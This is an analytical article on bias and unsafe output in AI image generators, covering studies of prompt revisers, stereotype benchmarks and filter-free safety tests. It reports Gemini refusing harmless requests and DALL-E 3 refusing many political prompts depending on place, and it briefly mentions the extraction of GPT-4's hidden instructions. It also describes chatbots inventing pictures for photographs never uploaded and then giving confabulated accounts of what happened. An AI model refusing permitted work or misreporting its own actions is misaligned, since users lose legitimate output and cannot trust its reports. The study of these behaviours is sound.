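FairPro needs no training, but it adds one call to the language model per prompt. Park and colleagues describe the extra running time as minimal. However, the encoder has to generate reasoning and an instruction token by token, so the extra time would be a larger share of the total for generators that finish a picture in a few steps.

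### Training data, standards and judges

Qwen-Image and SD3.5 differ in their training pictures, size and later fine-tuning as well as in their encoders. Any of these could affect whom they draw, so a comparison between groups of models can't isolate the cause. Running one model with several default instructions keeps everything else the same, so it can show that the instruction affects the pictures. It can't show that language-model encoders cause more skew than CLIP and T5. That would require training the same generator with each encoder and comparing the people each version draws.

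The even split is a debatable standard. In most countries the large majority of nurses are women, so a realistic set of nurses gets a poor score. An even spread over the study's seven ethnic groups would make one engineer in seven a Pacific Islander, which doesn't match the population of any large country. Age scores were the highest in the main test, and the researchers attribute this to prompts about jobs, which adults normally hold. Someone who prefers to match labour statistics or the user's country would rank the models differently. The within-model test shows that the mix of people changed, which is true under any of these standards, but it doesn't show which standard is right.

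The labels come from VLMs, which may share stereotypes with the systems they judge. If a judge labels people with short hair as men, it will do so with either instruction, so part of the error will cancel in the comparison, but not all of it. FairPro lowered SANA's score for body type from 0.823 to 0.745 according to the main judge, but InternVL3's labels showed almost no change on occupation prompts (0.916 and 0.915) and increases on two of the other levels. The effects on gender and ethnicity are more trustworthy, since both judges' labels showed clear decreases for both models.

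### Requests that contradict the stereotype

Users could avoid the problem by naming what they want, but only if the system draws it. Park and colleagues left stated attributes out of their scores, so their results don't show whether it does. *IMPLICIT-Bench* (Dai, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested this directly with 1,831 sets of three prompts. Each set describes one scene neutrally, then with a stereotypical attribute added, then with the opposite attribute. The stereotypes come from two older collections of sentences that people wrote to test language models.

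One set is about a mover helping with a relocation. Qwen-Image drew a man when the prompt didn't specify the mover's gender, and it still drew a man in every sampled image when the prompt asked for a woman.

Overall, Qwen3-VL judged that 52% of the neutral images showed the stereotype and 5% showed its opposite. GPT-5.4 judged the same images and put these rates at 37% and 3.5%. The two judges rarely contradicted each other outright, but GPT-5.4 answered "neither" more often. Neither set of rates describes ordinary use, because the researchers started with 4,705 candidate scenes and kept those where Qwen-Image's neutral images already leaned towards the stereotype.

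The researchers grouped the scenes by how many of the three neutral images showed the stereotype. The table gives the percentage of images that showed the requested attribute.

| Neutral images showing the stereotype | Stereotype requested | Opposite requested |
|---|---|---|
| 0 of 3 | 37.7 | 38.9 |
| 1 or 2 of 3 | 80.9 | 53.3 |
| 3 of 3 | 97.3 | 53.5 |

The 97.3% is unsurprising because the model drew the stereotype in these scenes without being asked. The failure rate for the opposite requests is more informative, as 31% of those images in the last group showed the stereotype the user had asked to avoid, compared with 3% in the first group. With new random seeds for 300 of the scenes, the share in the last group was 32%.

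Stable Diffusion 3, which uses the older CLIP and T5 encoders, did worse. In scenes where its own neutral images all showed the stereotype, it followed 96% of stereotype requests and 38% of opposite ones. Of the images for opposite requests, 48% showed the stereotype. SD3 has no chat template and no default instruction, so neither is necessary for this kind of failure. The newer encoder may help a system follow requests that differ from what it usually generates, although the two systems differ in too many other ways to be sure.

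The benchmark also provides little evidence that systems that match their prompts more often are generally more biased. Dai and colleagues rated neutral images from four systems for stereotyping on a scale from 0 to 5. OpenAI's GPT Image 2 matched its prompts most often, in 99.6% of images, and had the highest stereotype rating, 3.49, but Google's Nano Banana 2 matched them in 98.2% and had the lowest rating, 3.16. Nano Banana 2 returned no image for 21% of the requests, including 44% of those about race, so its rating covers a different set of prompts.

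As with FairPro, the attempts to reduce stereotypes in this study worked better when the language model was told which stereotype to avoid. Qwen3-VL was asked to rewrite the neutral prompts to make the images less stereotypical. When it wasn't told the stereotype, it turned the mover into a professional in work attire. When told that the issue was gender, it wrote "A mover helping with relocation, regardless of gender." The average stereotype rating fell from 3.39 to 3.01 without this information and to 2.60 with it. In both cases, fewer images matched the original prompt.

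Dai and colleagues also changed the conditioning without changing any words. They took the difference between the language model's vectors for "a woman mover" and "a man mover" and added twice that difference to the vectors for the neutral prompt. Over the whole benchmark, with the generator frozen, this method lowered the stereotype rating from 3.39 to 1.99, but it also lowered the share of images that matched the neutral prompt from 87.5% to 67.5%. Changing the language model's vectors can therefore greatly change whom the generator draws, even though removing the default instruction barely does.

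### Predicting the output

People who want to reproduce a picture usually record the prompt, the random seed and the model version. FairPro's results show that even with all three fixed, a sentence that the user never sees can change the people in the picture. If a hosted service edited its default instruction, customers could get a different mix of people from the same prompts even if the model stayed the same.

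The average scores probably understate how many individual pictures change. If one occupation shifts towards women and another towards men, the bias score may stay the same. On occupation prompts, removing SANA's instruction lowered the average similarity between two pictures for the same prompt from 0.871 to 0.836, a clearer change than the one in its bias score. Some of the added variety may be in clothing and backgrounds.

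The effect of an instruction is also hard to predict from its wording. An instruction about colours and shapes changed which occupations the language model associated with men, and a fixed instruction to be fair made the pictures slightly more skewed. A developer who edits the default instruction therefore has to generate and count pictures to find out what the edit did. FairPro makes this harder because it samples a new instruction for each prompt with some randomness, so an operator would have to log every instruction and the seed to reproduce a picture.

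## Audits and incidents in commercial systems

Qwen-Image and SANA are open models, so Park and colleagues could remove a default instruction and count the resulting pictures. Outsiders can't do this with ChatGPT or Gemini. They can only send prompts and look at the pictures, though some APIs also return the revised prompt.

Researchers can use that text to study the reviser separately from the generator. In *Prompt Revision as a Source of Cultural Bias in Text-to-Image Systems*, Urman, Lichtenegger and colleagues (2026) collected more than 26,000 revised prompts from three commercial systems and measured what the revisers added for different parts of the world. Earlier audits of cultural stereotypes examined only the finished pictures, which combine the effects of the reviser and the generator.

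### Everyday scenes in 31 settings

WORLDVIEW, the benchmark that Urman and colleagues released with their audit in September 2026, starts from 280 short English prompts, such as "a living room" and "a family". There are 20 prompts for each of 14 subjects, including housing, holidays, politics and policing. Each prompt goes to the system once as written and 31 more times with a place added, in a language people use there, so "a living room in Italy" is in Italian. The 31 pairings of language and place use 15 languages, and some places appear more than once, such as Switzerland in German, French and Italian. With the plain versions, this makes 8,960 prompts. Google Translate produced the translations, and native speakers checked and corrected them.

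The researchers sent the prompts to OpenAI's DALL-E 3 in January 2025, Google's Imagen 4 in March 2026 and OpenAI's GPT-Image-1.5 in April 2026. None is its company's newest system. OpenAI and Google chose the models that revise prompts for DALL-E 3 and Imagen 4, but developers can choose the chat model that does this for GPT-Image-1.5. The researchers picked gpt-5.4-nano, so their GPT-Image-1.5 results describe one possible set-up, which may differ from what people get in ChatGPT.

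The revisers add many details even when the prompt names no place. DALL-E 3's reviser turned "a family" into a picnic with an East Asian mother, a white father, and three children who are Black, South Asian and Middle Eastern. Imagen 4's reviser turned "a couple" into a man and a woman embracing on a beach at sunset.

### Markedness

In linguistics, the unmarked form of a word is the default one, and a marked form carries an extra signal, as "actress" does beside "actor". Urman and colleagues apply this idea to places. Their markedness score measures how much the revised prompt changes when the user names a place. For prompt p, system m and context c (a place paired with a language), it is

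markedness = 1 − cos(e(p, m, ∅), e(p, m, c))

Here e is the vector a small text model computes for the revised prompt, and ∅ means the user named no place. Two revised prompts with the same meaning have a cosine near 1 and score near 0.

Suppose the reviser turns "a living room" into a description of a grey sofa, a rug and a sunny window, and turns the Finnish version into a description of a pine floor, a basket of birch logs and snow outside the window. If the cosine between the vectors for the two descriptions is 0.55, the score for this prompt is 1 − 0.55 = 0.45. The score for Finland in Finnish is the average over all the prompts.

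The United States had the lowest markedness in all three systems, from 0.21 to 0.31. The United Kingdom came next, at 0.24 to 0.35, followed by Germany. Finland in Finnish scored highest, reaching 0.47 with DALL-E 3, and Middle Eastern and North African contexts scored almost as high. The three systems' rankings were moderately similar. Kendall's τ, which is 1 for identical rankings and about 0 for unrelated ones, was between 0.57 and 0.67 for each pair.

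Adding "in the United States" changes the revised prompt less than adding any other place. This is consistent with the revisers defaulting to a roughly American setting when the user names none. A large change isn't a fault in itself, since a living room in Finland should look different from one with no stated location.

Language may explain part of the ranking. The American and British prompts are in English, like the plain ones, while the Finnish prompts are translated. But Germany scored third lowest with prompts in German, so a foreign language alone doesn't produce a high score. Revision also varies from run to run. Two revisions of the same plain prompt would rarely match, so some of the American score probably comes from this variation. The length of the revised prompts had almost no correlation with markedness (−0.031).

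### Flattening

Markedness shows that the reviser changed a prompt, but it could change every Finnish prompt in a different and appropriate way. The flattening score measures whether the reviser keeps adding the same few words.

The researchers first listed the content words in each revised prompt that weren't in the original, leaving out place names. They then scored each added word with TF-IDF, a standard measure that is high for words that are common in one context and rare in the others. In the living-room example, "sofa" would score low because revisers add sofas everywhere, and "birch" would score high for Finland. The flattening score combines two shares:

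prevalence = distinctive words added for the context / all different words added for it

spread = prompts that received at least one of the context's ten most distinctive words / all prompts

flattening = (prevalence + spread) / 2

A word counts as distinctive if its TF-IDF score is in the top quarter for that system. The Finnish living room prompt adds to Finland's spread if its revision contains at least one of the ten words, such as "pine", "birch" or "snow". A spread near 1 means that almost every revision contains at least one of the ten, whether the prompt was about housing, advertising or the police.

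Swiss and Nordic contexts had the highest scores. Switzerland scored above 0.48 in all three languages on all three systems, and Finland scored 0.55 in Swedish with GPT-Image-1.5. In these contexts, the ten most distinctive words appeared in 77% to 96% of the prompts. The United States, Germany and Romania had the lowest average scores. Romania received many distinctive words, but mostly in prompts where they were relevant.

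The combined score is an ordinary average of prevalence and spread, so a high value on one can make up for a low value on the other. This conflicts with its purpose, since Urman and colleagues say that flattening requires both to be high and that they chose the average to penalise contexts where only one is. In the Swiss and Nordic contexts, only 15% to 22% of the added vocabulary was distinctive, below the average of about a quarter. A prevalence of 0.18 and a spread of 0.92 still give a score of 0.55. With a geometric mean, which does penalise imbalance, the same context would score 0.41 and rank below one with 0.45 on both. The spread figures are easier to interpret, and they support the main finding without the combined score.

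The added words are national clichés. All three systems added "snow", "pine" and "birch" to prompts about Finland, including prompts about politics and family life. Prompts about Switzerland gained "alps", "chalet" and "fondue", those about Egypt "pyramid" and "sphinx", and those about Mexico "sombrero" and "mariachi". In one revision, DALL-E 3 placed an Australian opposition politician in front of the Sydney Opera House, with a koala in the foreground. Another revision put the pyramids behind someone jogging along the Nile in Cairo. Revisers also add clichés about the United States, such as "picket", "eagle" and "baseball", but to fewer prompts.

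The researchers decided for themselves which words were stereotypical, and some words on the lists are noise. GPT-Image-1.5 returned 52.6% of its revised prompts in languages other than English, and the researchers translated these by machine. Its most distinctive words for China include "tidy" and "locate", which look like translation artifacts. The finding for Finland and Switzerland doesn't depend on the translations, because DALL-E 3 and Imagen 4 returned only English and added much the same words.

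### Pictures from original and revised prompts

When both the revised prompt and the picture include a koala, the reviser may not be responsible for the one in the picture, because the generator may have learned to associate Australia with koalas from its own training data. In the commercial systems, places with more heavily marked text also tended to have more heavily marked pictures, but the correlation was weak for DALL-E 3 (0.27) and GPT-Image-1.5 (0.28) and moderate for Imagen 4 (0.50).

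To separate the two explanations, Urman and colleagues ran the original prompts and GPT-Image-1.5's revisions of them through each of two open generators, SDXL Lightning (a fast member of the Stable Diffusion family) and FLUX.2 [dev]. They kept all other settings the same. The VLM Qwen2.5-VL-7B then described every picture, and the researchers calculated flattening from the words in these descriptions.

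| Context | SDXL, original | SDXL, revised | FLUX.2, original | FLUX.2, revised |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Australia | 0.695 | 0.851 | 0.897 | 0.980 |
| India | 0.987 | 1.020 | 1.010 | 1.030 |
| United Kingdom | 0.715 | 0.956 | 0.850 | 1.290 |
| United States | 0.588 | 0.627 | 0.629 | 0.636 |
| Average | 0.75 | 0.86 | 0.85 | 0.98 |

Flattening rose in every case, but several of these scores exceed 1, which is impossible for an average of two shares. They may be the sum of prevalence and spread instead, so they shouldn't be compared with the scores for the revised text. The United Kingdom accounts for about four-fifths of the increase on FLUX.2. With only four contexts, the researchers ran no significance test on these differences.

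Markedness in the pictures also rose. The increase was significant for all four places on FLUX.2 and for all but India on SDXL. This is weaker evidence of stereotyping than it seems, because the typical increase on FLUX.2 was largest for the United States (0.084) and smallest for India (0.033). A long, detailed rewrite probably moves a picture away from the plain version whatever the country.

The frequencies of individual words are more convincing. On FLUX.2, "jack", as in Union Jack, appeared in the descriptions of 11.7% of British pictures from original prompts and 39.8% of those from revised prompts. "Desert" rose from 0% to 14.3% of descriptions of Australian pictures, and "suburban" from 1.8% to 12.9% of descriptions of American ones. The two versions of each picture came from the same generator, so the revised text must have caused the difference.

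SDXL's pictures gained fewer national symbols. Several words that became more common in them, such as "sunrise", "sunset" and "horizon", aren't specific to any country. SDXL uses CLIP as its encoder, so the end of a long revised prompt may have exceeded the token limit.

India was a partial exception. Both generators drew recognisably Indian details from the unrevised prompts, including bindis and dhotis on FLUX.2. On SDXL, "unpaved" fell from 6.7% of the Indian pictures to none after revision, while marigolds and rickshaws became distinctive. An unpaved street is arguably a stereotype too, so here the reviser partly replaced one set of clichés with another.

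The test covers four English-speaking contexts and the revisions of one small chat model. The researchers later added Switzerland, which scores much higher on flattening. They compared pictures from three versions of each prompt: a translation into German, French or Italian; the English prompt with "in Switzerland" added; and GPT-Image-1.5's revision of that English prompt. The last two versions differ only in what the reviser contributed, and the revision added fondue and lederhosen to the pictures, although lederhosen are better known from Bavaria and Austria. Switching from a translation to the unrevised English prompt added or removed unrelated things such as billboards and stovetops. The researchers didn't exclude pictures in which the generator had failed to understand the translated prompt, so this comparison may overstate the effect of language.

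All the measurements of the pictures also depend on Qwen2.5-VL's descriptions. A VLM that associates Britain with Union Jacks might describe some that aren't there. The researchers checked 150 pictures by hand and found no invented cultural details, though they call this check informal.

These results show that a reviser can cause stereotyped pictures, but not how much of the stereotyping in GPT-Image-1.5's own pictures comes from its reviser, because the test used other generators. As a rough indication, an average of 33% of the words distinctive in descriptions of GPT-Image-1.5's pictures were also distinctive in its revised prompts, compared with 44% for DALL-E 3 and 46% for Imagen 4. These shares include details that the generator might have drawn without the revision. A more direct test would compare one commercial system's pictures with revision on and off.

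Prompt revision can also make it harder to get a particular picture. *ChatGPT image bias* (Popular AI, 2026) describes an experiment that Microsoft Research summarised in 2024, in which 1,891 participants wrote more than 18,000 prompts to try to reproduce a target picture. DALL-E 3 did better than DALL-E 2, but automatic revision reduced its advantage by 58%. The task favours exact wording because any detail the reviser adds is likely to be wrong. Someone with only a vague idea of a picture might benefit from the additions.

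### Refused political prompts

The audit also recorded which prompts the systems refused. Imagen 4 produced a picture for all 8,960 prompts. DALL-E 3 refused many of the political prompts, and its refusal rate depended heavily on the place and language.

| Context | Political prompts refused by DALL-E 3 |
|---|---|
| China, in Simplified Chinese | 72% |
| Taiwan, in Traditional Chinese | 66% |
| Ukraine, in Ukrainian | 52% |
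| Russia, in Russian | 50% |
| English-speaking contexts | under 17% |

The researchers requested five pictures per prompt from DALL-E 3 and tried up to five times for each, so these refusals weren't occasional glitches. They asked for the same scenes everywhere, and a user in Taiwan who wanted a picture of local politics was much more likely to get nothing than a user in Australia making the equivalent request.

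Urman and colleagues note that the most affected places are non-Western and often undemocratic. But Taiwan and Ukraine are democracies, so a filter triggered by geopolitical conflict would fit the figures better than one triggered by authoritarian governments. The filter might also be triggered by language, since each prompt changed both the place and the language. The API returned no revised prompt for refused requests, so it is impossible to tell whether the reviser, a separate checker or a check on the finished picture blocked them.

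In the audit's detailed results, GPT-Image-1.5's refusals are spread over policing and crime, immigration and politics, with at most 20% in each and no major differences between places. This differs from DALL-E 3's pattern, although the audit's main text groups the two systems together. They are more than a year apart, so OpenAI may have changed its filters.

### Google's suspension of pictures of people

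In February 2024, Google's Gemini app added details that users didn't want and refused ordinary requests. Gizmodo (2024) describes pictures of Black Nazi soldiers and Black Vikings, and complaints that the app wouldn't draw white people. Google stopped Gemini from generating pictures of people on February 22, according to Android Central's *Google explains what went wrong with Gemini's AI image generation*.

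The next day, Prabhakar Raghavan, a senior vice president at Google, published the company's explanation, *Gemini image generation got it wrong. We'll do better* (Raghavan, 2024). He wrote that the feature had launched three weeks earlier and ran on an image model called Imagen 2. Google had tuned the feature to avoid violent or sexual images and pictures of real people. Google had also tuned it to show a range of people, because someone who asks for football players probably doesn't want them all to have the same ethnicity.

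Raghavan names two failures. The tuning for variety "failed to account for cases that should clearly not show a range", which explains the images of Vikings. The model also became much more cautious over time than Google intended, and it refused some harmless prompts because it treated them as sensitive. Raghavan gives "a white veterinarian with a dog" as an example of a request that Gemini should follow exactly, and denies that Google meant Gemini to refuse pictures of any group.

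Google's account establishes that its own tuning caused the unwanted variety, but not which part of the system it tuned. Google could have used a reviser to add ethnicities to the prompts or fine-tuned Imagen 2 on more varied pictures, and either method would produce the same images of Vikings.

Evidence from OpenAI's systems makes a reviser plausible. Popular AI recounts that Derek Leben extracted GPT-4's hidden instructions in December 2023, and that he and Vincent Conitzer described them two months later. The instructions required the chat model to specify gender and ancestry when describing people for the image generator, and to choose each ancestry with "EQUAL probability". Leben and Conitzer reported that this rule had disappeared by January 2024. That month, a developer complained that DALL-E 3's API had rewritten a prompt about a girl named Kate cooking with friends, making the children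 Caucasian, Hispanic, South Asian, Black and Middle Eastern. The picnic family in the WORLDVIEW audit, from a year later, looks much the same.

Applying such a rule to a prompt about Viking warriors would produce roughly the pictures that Gemini produced. But this evidence is about other systems, so the claim that Gemini's reviser added the ethnicities is still an inference.

The inference is stronger for the refusals. Imagen 2 is a diffusion generator, so it is unlikely to have refused anything by itself. Raghavan said that prompts were misinterpreted as sensitive, which suggests that a component that processed the text of the request was responsible. This could have been Gemini's chat model or a separate filter, and a filter need not be a large language model.

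Gemini and the revisers in the audit both added something to nearly every prompt of a certain kind, whether or not it suited the request. Gemini added variety without regard to what was typical of a place and period, while the revisers exaggerated what was typical, as with the snow in Finnish law offices.

### Restoring photographs that don't exist

In June 2026, people reported that ChatGPT would "restore" a photograph they had never uploaded, often with disturbing results. Android Authority's *ChatGPT and Gemini are 'restoring' blank images into creepy, unsettling nightmare-fuel* traces the reports to a post on X by Kris Kashtanova. Other users tried Kashtanova's prompt and posted the results. TechNews' *未上傳檔案也能無中生有怪圖？* (2026) says the prompt told ChatGPT to repair the attached photograph without asking questions or requesting another upload, and describes the pictures as grotesque and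 surreal.

Gemini had done something similar more than a month before. In *Gemini's Nano Banana 2 can hallucinate images it was never given*, Ludditus (2026) described on May 1 asking Gemini to redraw an attached picture so that "the fat cat was afraid of the mouse". Nothing was attached, but Gemini returned a picture without mentioning the missing attachment. Ludditus got the idea from a Reddit user who was puzzled after seeing the same behaviour.

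Android Authority's reporter then tested both products, with different results.

| What the reporter supplied | ChatGPT | Gemini |
|---|---|---|
| No image | Replied that no image was attached | Invented pictures |
| A blank white image | Invented strange, sometimes disgusting scenes | Returned the white image |

ChatGPT kept pointing out that nothing was attached, even when the reporter insisted otherwise. This conflicts with the posts on X, but chat models' answers vary from run to run, and OpenAI may have changed something in the meantime. Most of Gemini's inventions were odd but harmless. The reporter considered one so extreme that the site didn't publish it.

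None of these reports establishes a cause. Android Authority asked OpenAI and Google for comment, but its article includes no reply from either. The reporter suspects the cause is a prompt that both orders an image and forbids questions. That is plausible, because forbidding questions discourages the most sensible response, asking for the photograph. But it can't be the whole explanation, since ChatGPT did object in the reporter's own test.

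The chatbots' explanations don't settle the matter either. ChatGPT told the reporter that the result was "a hallucinated scene rather than a restoration", and Gemini told Ludditus that it had had a "phantom image" moment. A chat model can produce such an explanation from the conversation alone, without any record of how the image was generated.

At least two explanations fit what is known about these systems. The chat model may have made up a photograph and described it in the revised prompt. Or it may have passed on a bare request to restore a photograph, leaving the generator to fill in the rest from noise and its training data. In either case, the chat model would have been the natural place to catch the mistake, since it handles the request first. A developer could test the two explanations by sending the request through the API without an attachment and checking whether the revised prompt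 describes the frightening scene.

The disturbing content is harder to explain, and it may be less typical than it appears. People are more likely to post a nightmarish picture than a dull one, so the posts don't show how often the prompt produced either. The incident does show a limit of checking prompts, because a request to restore a photograph contains nothing for a filter to block. If the chat model passes the request on unchanged, only a check on the finished picture can stop a harmful result.

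### Access to revised prompts

The proposed test works only if the API returns its revised prompts. OpenAI's API does, and Imagen 4's did during the audit. The web interfaces that most people use don't show them, so a ChatGPT user who gets an unexpected koala can't tell whether the revised prompt included it.

Auditors can also lose access to revised prompts. Urman and colleagues had planned to audit xAI's image system as well, but xAI stopped returning revised prompts around March 2026, before the audit began. The system still revised prompts, and the API's responses still included a field for the revised text, but the field was always empty.

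The audit therefore covers two companies, both of which disclosed their revisions. The similar results across their three systems suggest that the problem isn't specific to one company, but services that hide their revisions could be better or worse. Even when the revised text is available, outsiders can't see the instructions the reviser was following. For example, they can't tell whether OpenAI asked for the ethnicities in DALL-E 3's picnic family or the language model added them unprompted.

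Urman and colleagues have published WORLDVIEW's prompts, the revised prompts they collected and their scoring code, so other researchers can repeat the audit when a company changes its reviser, if the company still discloses the revised text.

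## Comparisons of unsafe output across kinds of generator

Auditors of commercial systems see only the pictures that get past the filters. With open models, researchers can switch the filters off and count what the generators produce without them. In March 2026, Leng and colleagues, a team led by the CISPA Helmholtz Center for Information Security in Germany, did this to compare unified models with diffusion models. They found that the unified models produced more unsafe pictures, and they attribute this to a better understanding of language. If they are right, the more capable language models that developers now use as encoders could make image generators less safe.

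### Seven models without filters

The diffusion models were Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large (SD3.5 Large) and its faster variant, Large Turbo. The unified models were BAGEL, Janus, Janus Pro, TokenFlow and VILA-U. Each model drew ten images for each of 1,184 prompts, which makes 82,880 images. The prompts cover sexual, violent, disturbing, hateful and political content and come from five sets:

- 500 offensive posts from 4chan, an anonymous message board
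- 404 prompts from Lexica, a site for sharing Stable Diffusion pictures
- 220 prompts from I2P, a research collection
- 30 prompts that insert a harmful phrase into a fixed template
- 30 longer versions of the template prompts, which the researchers wrote by hand as full sentences

OpenAI's moderation service labelled each image safe or unsafe. It had agreed with human annotators on 89% of 400 test images, compared with 74% and 59% for two other classifiers. A prompt's unsafe score is the share of its ten images labelled unsafe, and a model's score on a set of prompts is the average of its prompts' scores.

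The diffusion models scored lower for unsafe output in most comparisons. On the long prompts, SD3.5 Large scored 0.280 and Large Turbo 0.200, while the unified models ranged from 0.300 for TokenFlow to 0.613 for Janus Pro. Each score is based on 300 images, so TokenFlow produced only six more unsafe images than SD3.5 Large, and Janus Pro about 100 more.

### When failure looks like safety

The diffusion models often failed to draw a recognisable scene. Some of their images were black patches or meaningless pixels, and others just displayed the words of the prompt. Given a vulgar remark that a place is filthy, Janus and VILA-U drew squalid surroundings, but both Stable Diffusion models drew words from the remark. Safety classifiers usually classify such images as safe, so Leng and colleagues argue that the diffusion models scored low for unsafe output partly because they didn't understand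 the prompts.

To check this, they took 50 of the 4chan prompts with varied and complicated wording and made a harmless version of each by replacing only the offensive words. The table shows the percentage of broken images.

| Model | Harmless versions | Harmful prompts |
|---|---|---|
| SD3.5 Large | 75.5 | 80.0 |
| SD3.5 Large Turbo | 66.5 | 66.0 |
| Janus | 5.5 | 4.5 |
| TokenFlow | 4.5 | 0 |
| BAGEL | 4.0 | 4.5 |
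| Janus Pro | 0 | 0 |
| VILA-U | 0 | 0 |

The Stable Diffusion models failed about as often on the harmless versions of the prompts, so the offensive words weren't the main cause of the failures. A safeguard trained into the model would have mostly affected the harmful prompts. The classifier labelled 99.4% of the broken images from harmful prompts as safe.

It is less certain that the models failed to understand the words. They may have drawn lettering because they learned to associate slangy sentences with screenshots and memes. In either case, a broken image is no evidence of what the model would draw from the same request in plainer words.

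The researchers also translated the long prompts into Chinese. Both diffusion models scored zero on every translated prompt because their images were broken or unrelated to the request. The unified models, Janus and VILA-U, averaged 0.183 and 0.243. They had scored 0.373 and 0.460 on the English originals, even after a filter removed some of their unsafe images, so they probably understood the Chinese prompts less well too.

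This result is more likely than any other in the study to come from the text encoder, which also supplied the multilingual ability in *Lens*. The zero result for non-English prompts offers little protection, since a user could translate the prompt into English first.

### Correcting the score for broken images

Let b be the share of images that are broken, q the share of broken images that the classifier labels unsafe, and u the share of intact images that it labels unsafe. Then

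score = (1 − b)·u + b·q

If the classifier labels every broken image safe, q is zero and u = score / (1 − b).

Suppose a generator draws 100 images, of which 80 are broken, and 10 of the other 20 are unsafe. Its score is 0.10 over all images, but 0.10 / 0.20 = 0.50 over intact images. A second generator that draws 100 intact images, 10 of them unsafe, also scores 0.10 over all images, but the first generator's intact images are five times as likely to be unsafe.

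This correction can be roughly estimated for the 4chan prompts. With an external filter on, SD3.5 Large scored 0.027 on them, Large Turbo scored 0.014, and the unified models scored between 0.100 and 0.369. If the broken-image rates from the 50 prompts applied to all 500, the corrected scores would be about 0.14 for SD3.5 Large, which is within the range of the unified models, and about 0.04 for Large Turbo, which is below it. The real correction is probably smaller, because the researchers chose those 50 prompts for their difficult wording.

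The paper doesn't report broken-image rates for the long prompts, where the gap between SD3.5 Large and Janus Pro was widest. Broken images could explain that whole gap only if at least 54% of SD3.5 Large's images were broken (1 − 0.280/0.613). A rate of 7% would be enough to explain the gap between SD3.5 Large and TokenFlow.

The corrected score is also biased, because a model's intact images come mostly from the prompts it understood, and these may be the most explicit ones. The 0.50 in the example therefore doesn't predict what the generator would do if it understood every prompt.

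### Other differences between the groups

The seven models differ in training data, architecture and safety filtering as well as in how well they understand language. SD3.5 also contains a language model, T5, which it uses alongside CLIP. The main comparison includes no diffusion generator with a VLM as its encoder, such as Qwen-Image, so it can't separate the effect of a better language component from that of a unified design.

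Leng and colleagues tested another possible explanation, that the unified models' language component makes harmful prompts worse before generating the image. They asked three of the models to rephrase the long prompts and measured the toxicity of the rewrites on a scale from 0 to 1. Average toxicity fell from 0.368 to 0.247 for BAGEL, 0.210 for Janus and 0.117 for Janus Pro. Janus Pro had the highest unsafe score on these prompts but wrote the least toxic versions. The test covers only text that the models wrote on request, which may differ from what their hidden states represent during image generation.

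The study's appendices add an external filter, a second safety classifier and two more diffusion models, DALL-E 2 and FLUX.1 [schnell]. DALL-E 2 is hard to compare because OpenAI's own filters rejected many of the requests. FLUX.1 [schnell] uses the same older encoders as SD3.5. The table gives scores on the long prompts.

| Model | Main classifier, external filter on | Second classifier, filter off |
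|---|---|---|
| SD3.5 Large | 0.190 | 0.383 |
| SD3.5 Large Turbo | 0.150 | 0.337 |
| FLUX.1 [schnell] | not given | 0.350 |
| BAGEL | 0.327 | 0.613 |
| Janus | 0.373 | 0.313 |
| Janus Pro | 0.443 | 0.657 |
| TokenFlow | 0.300 | 0.397 |
| VILA-U | 0.460 | 0.443 |

With the filter on, the unified models still scored higher on these prompts. TokenFlow scored 0.300 both with and without the filter. It can't draw sexually explicit images, so a filter that mainly catches nudity would have little to remove.

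Leng and colleagues consider the second classifier's results consistent with the first's. The group averages differ in the same direction under both classifiers, but under the second the groups overlap. All three diffusion models scored higher than Janus, and SD3.5 Large came within 0.014 of TokenFlow. On the short template prompts, all three scored higher than both Janus and TokenFlow. The second classifier agrees with people less often, so its results deserve less weight, but a clean division between the two kinds of generator should not depend on the choice of classifier.

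### Newer diffusion generators

In *UniSAFE*, Lee, Cho and colleagues (2026) tested the combination missing from the CISPA comparison. They wrote prompts based on 781 descriptions of harmful pictures, and three multimodal models judged the results. Qwen-Image, a diffusion generator with a VLM encoder, had the highest unsafe rate of all the systems at 73.1%, followed by BAGEL at 66.8% and Janus Pro at 64.1%. The lowest rate among the open unified models was 42.6%.

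A generator can therefore draw many unsafe pictures without being a unified model. Qwen-Image's result fits the idea that understanding is what matters, but the test included no diffusion model with an older encoder, and Lee and colleagues didn't count broken images.

They also report a correlation of 0.53 between models' GenEval scores and their unsafe rates for images, and conclude that better models are riskier. That figure matches the correlation for unsafe rates on plain text-to-image prompts, but the table that lists the GenEval scores pairs them with averages over several image tasks, which give a correlation of about −0.28. Both correlations are based on four models, too few to show whether better models are riskier or safer.

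Wang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *InGuard*, compared four recent diffusion generators with a unified model, InternVL-U. A VLM had written the prompts by describing real pictures. On 2,400 prompts for sexual images, these percentages of the results were unsafe:

| Model | Unsafe images (%) |
|---|---|
| HunyuanImage-2.1 | 76.9 |
| Z-Image-Turbo | 64.1 |
| Qwen-Image-2512 | 51.7 |
| InternVL-U (unified) | 47.1 |
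| FLUX.2-klein (base version) | 30.5 |

The researchers also ran five older sets of sexual prompts, and InternVL-U produced fewer unsafe images than HunyuanImage-2.1 and Z-Image-Turbo on every set. A unified design evidently isn't always riskier among generators with modern language components.

The encoder alone doesn't explain the differences in unsafe output either. Z-Image-Turbo produced twice as many unsafe images as FLUX.2-klein, though both use Qwen3 language models as encoders. Black Forest Labs filtered sexual material out of the training data for the larger FLUX.2 [dev], and similar filtering could explain FLUX.2-klein's low rate. Developers may filter gore less, and all five models produced unsafe images for between 72% and 91% of gore prompts. The researchers caution that their figures don't isolate the effects of filtering or architecture.

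### Changing only the encoder or the data

Controlled training can isolate these effects. In *No Safe Dose*, Friedrich, Helff and colleagues (2026) trained a diffusion generator with 1.2 billion parameters many times, changing only the encoder or the training images. Each version generated one image for each of 10,000 prompts, 9,000 of which were meant to elicit harmful content. The table shows the percentage of unsafe images.

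| Encoder | No pictures flagged unsafe in training | 1.2% flagged unsafe |
|---|---|---|
| T5-Gemma | 16.6 | 20.6 |
| CLIP | 14.7 | 18.5 |
| SafeCLIP | 9.6 | 13.0 |

T5-Gemma, the most modern of the three encoders, led to the most unsafe images, as expected from the CISPA team's explanation. But it exceeded CLIP by only about two percentage points, which could be chance. When the researchers repeated the T5-Gemma version trained without unsafe pictures, using different random seeds for training and image generation, the rate of unsafe images varied from 11.4% to 20.1%, although a later rerun differed from its counterpart by less than half a point.

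SafeCLIP, a version of CLIP retrained to ignore unsafe content, fell below that entire range. This is good evidence that an encoder can affect how much unsafe material a generator draws. On ordinary captions, the SafeCLIP and CLIP versions got nearly the same quality scores, so generally worse pictures don't explain the drop. None of the three encoders is a VLM or a chat model, so the effect of the newest kind of encoder remains untested.

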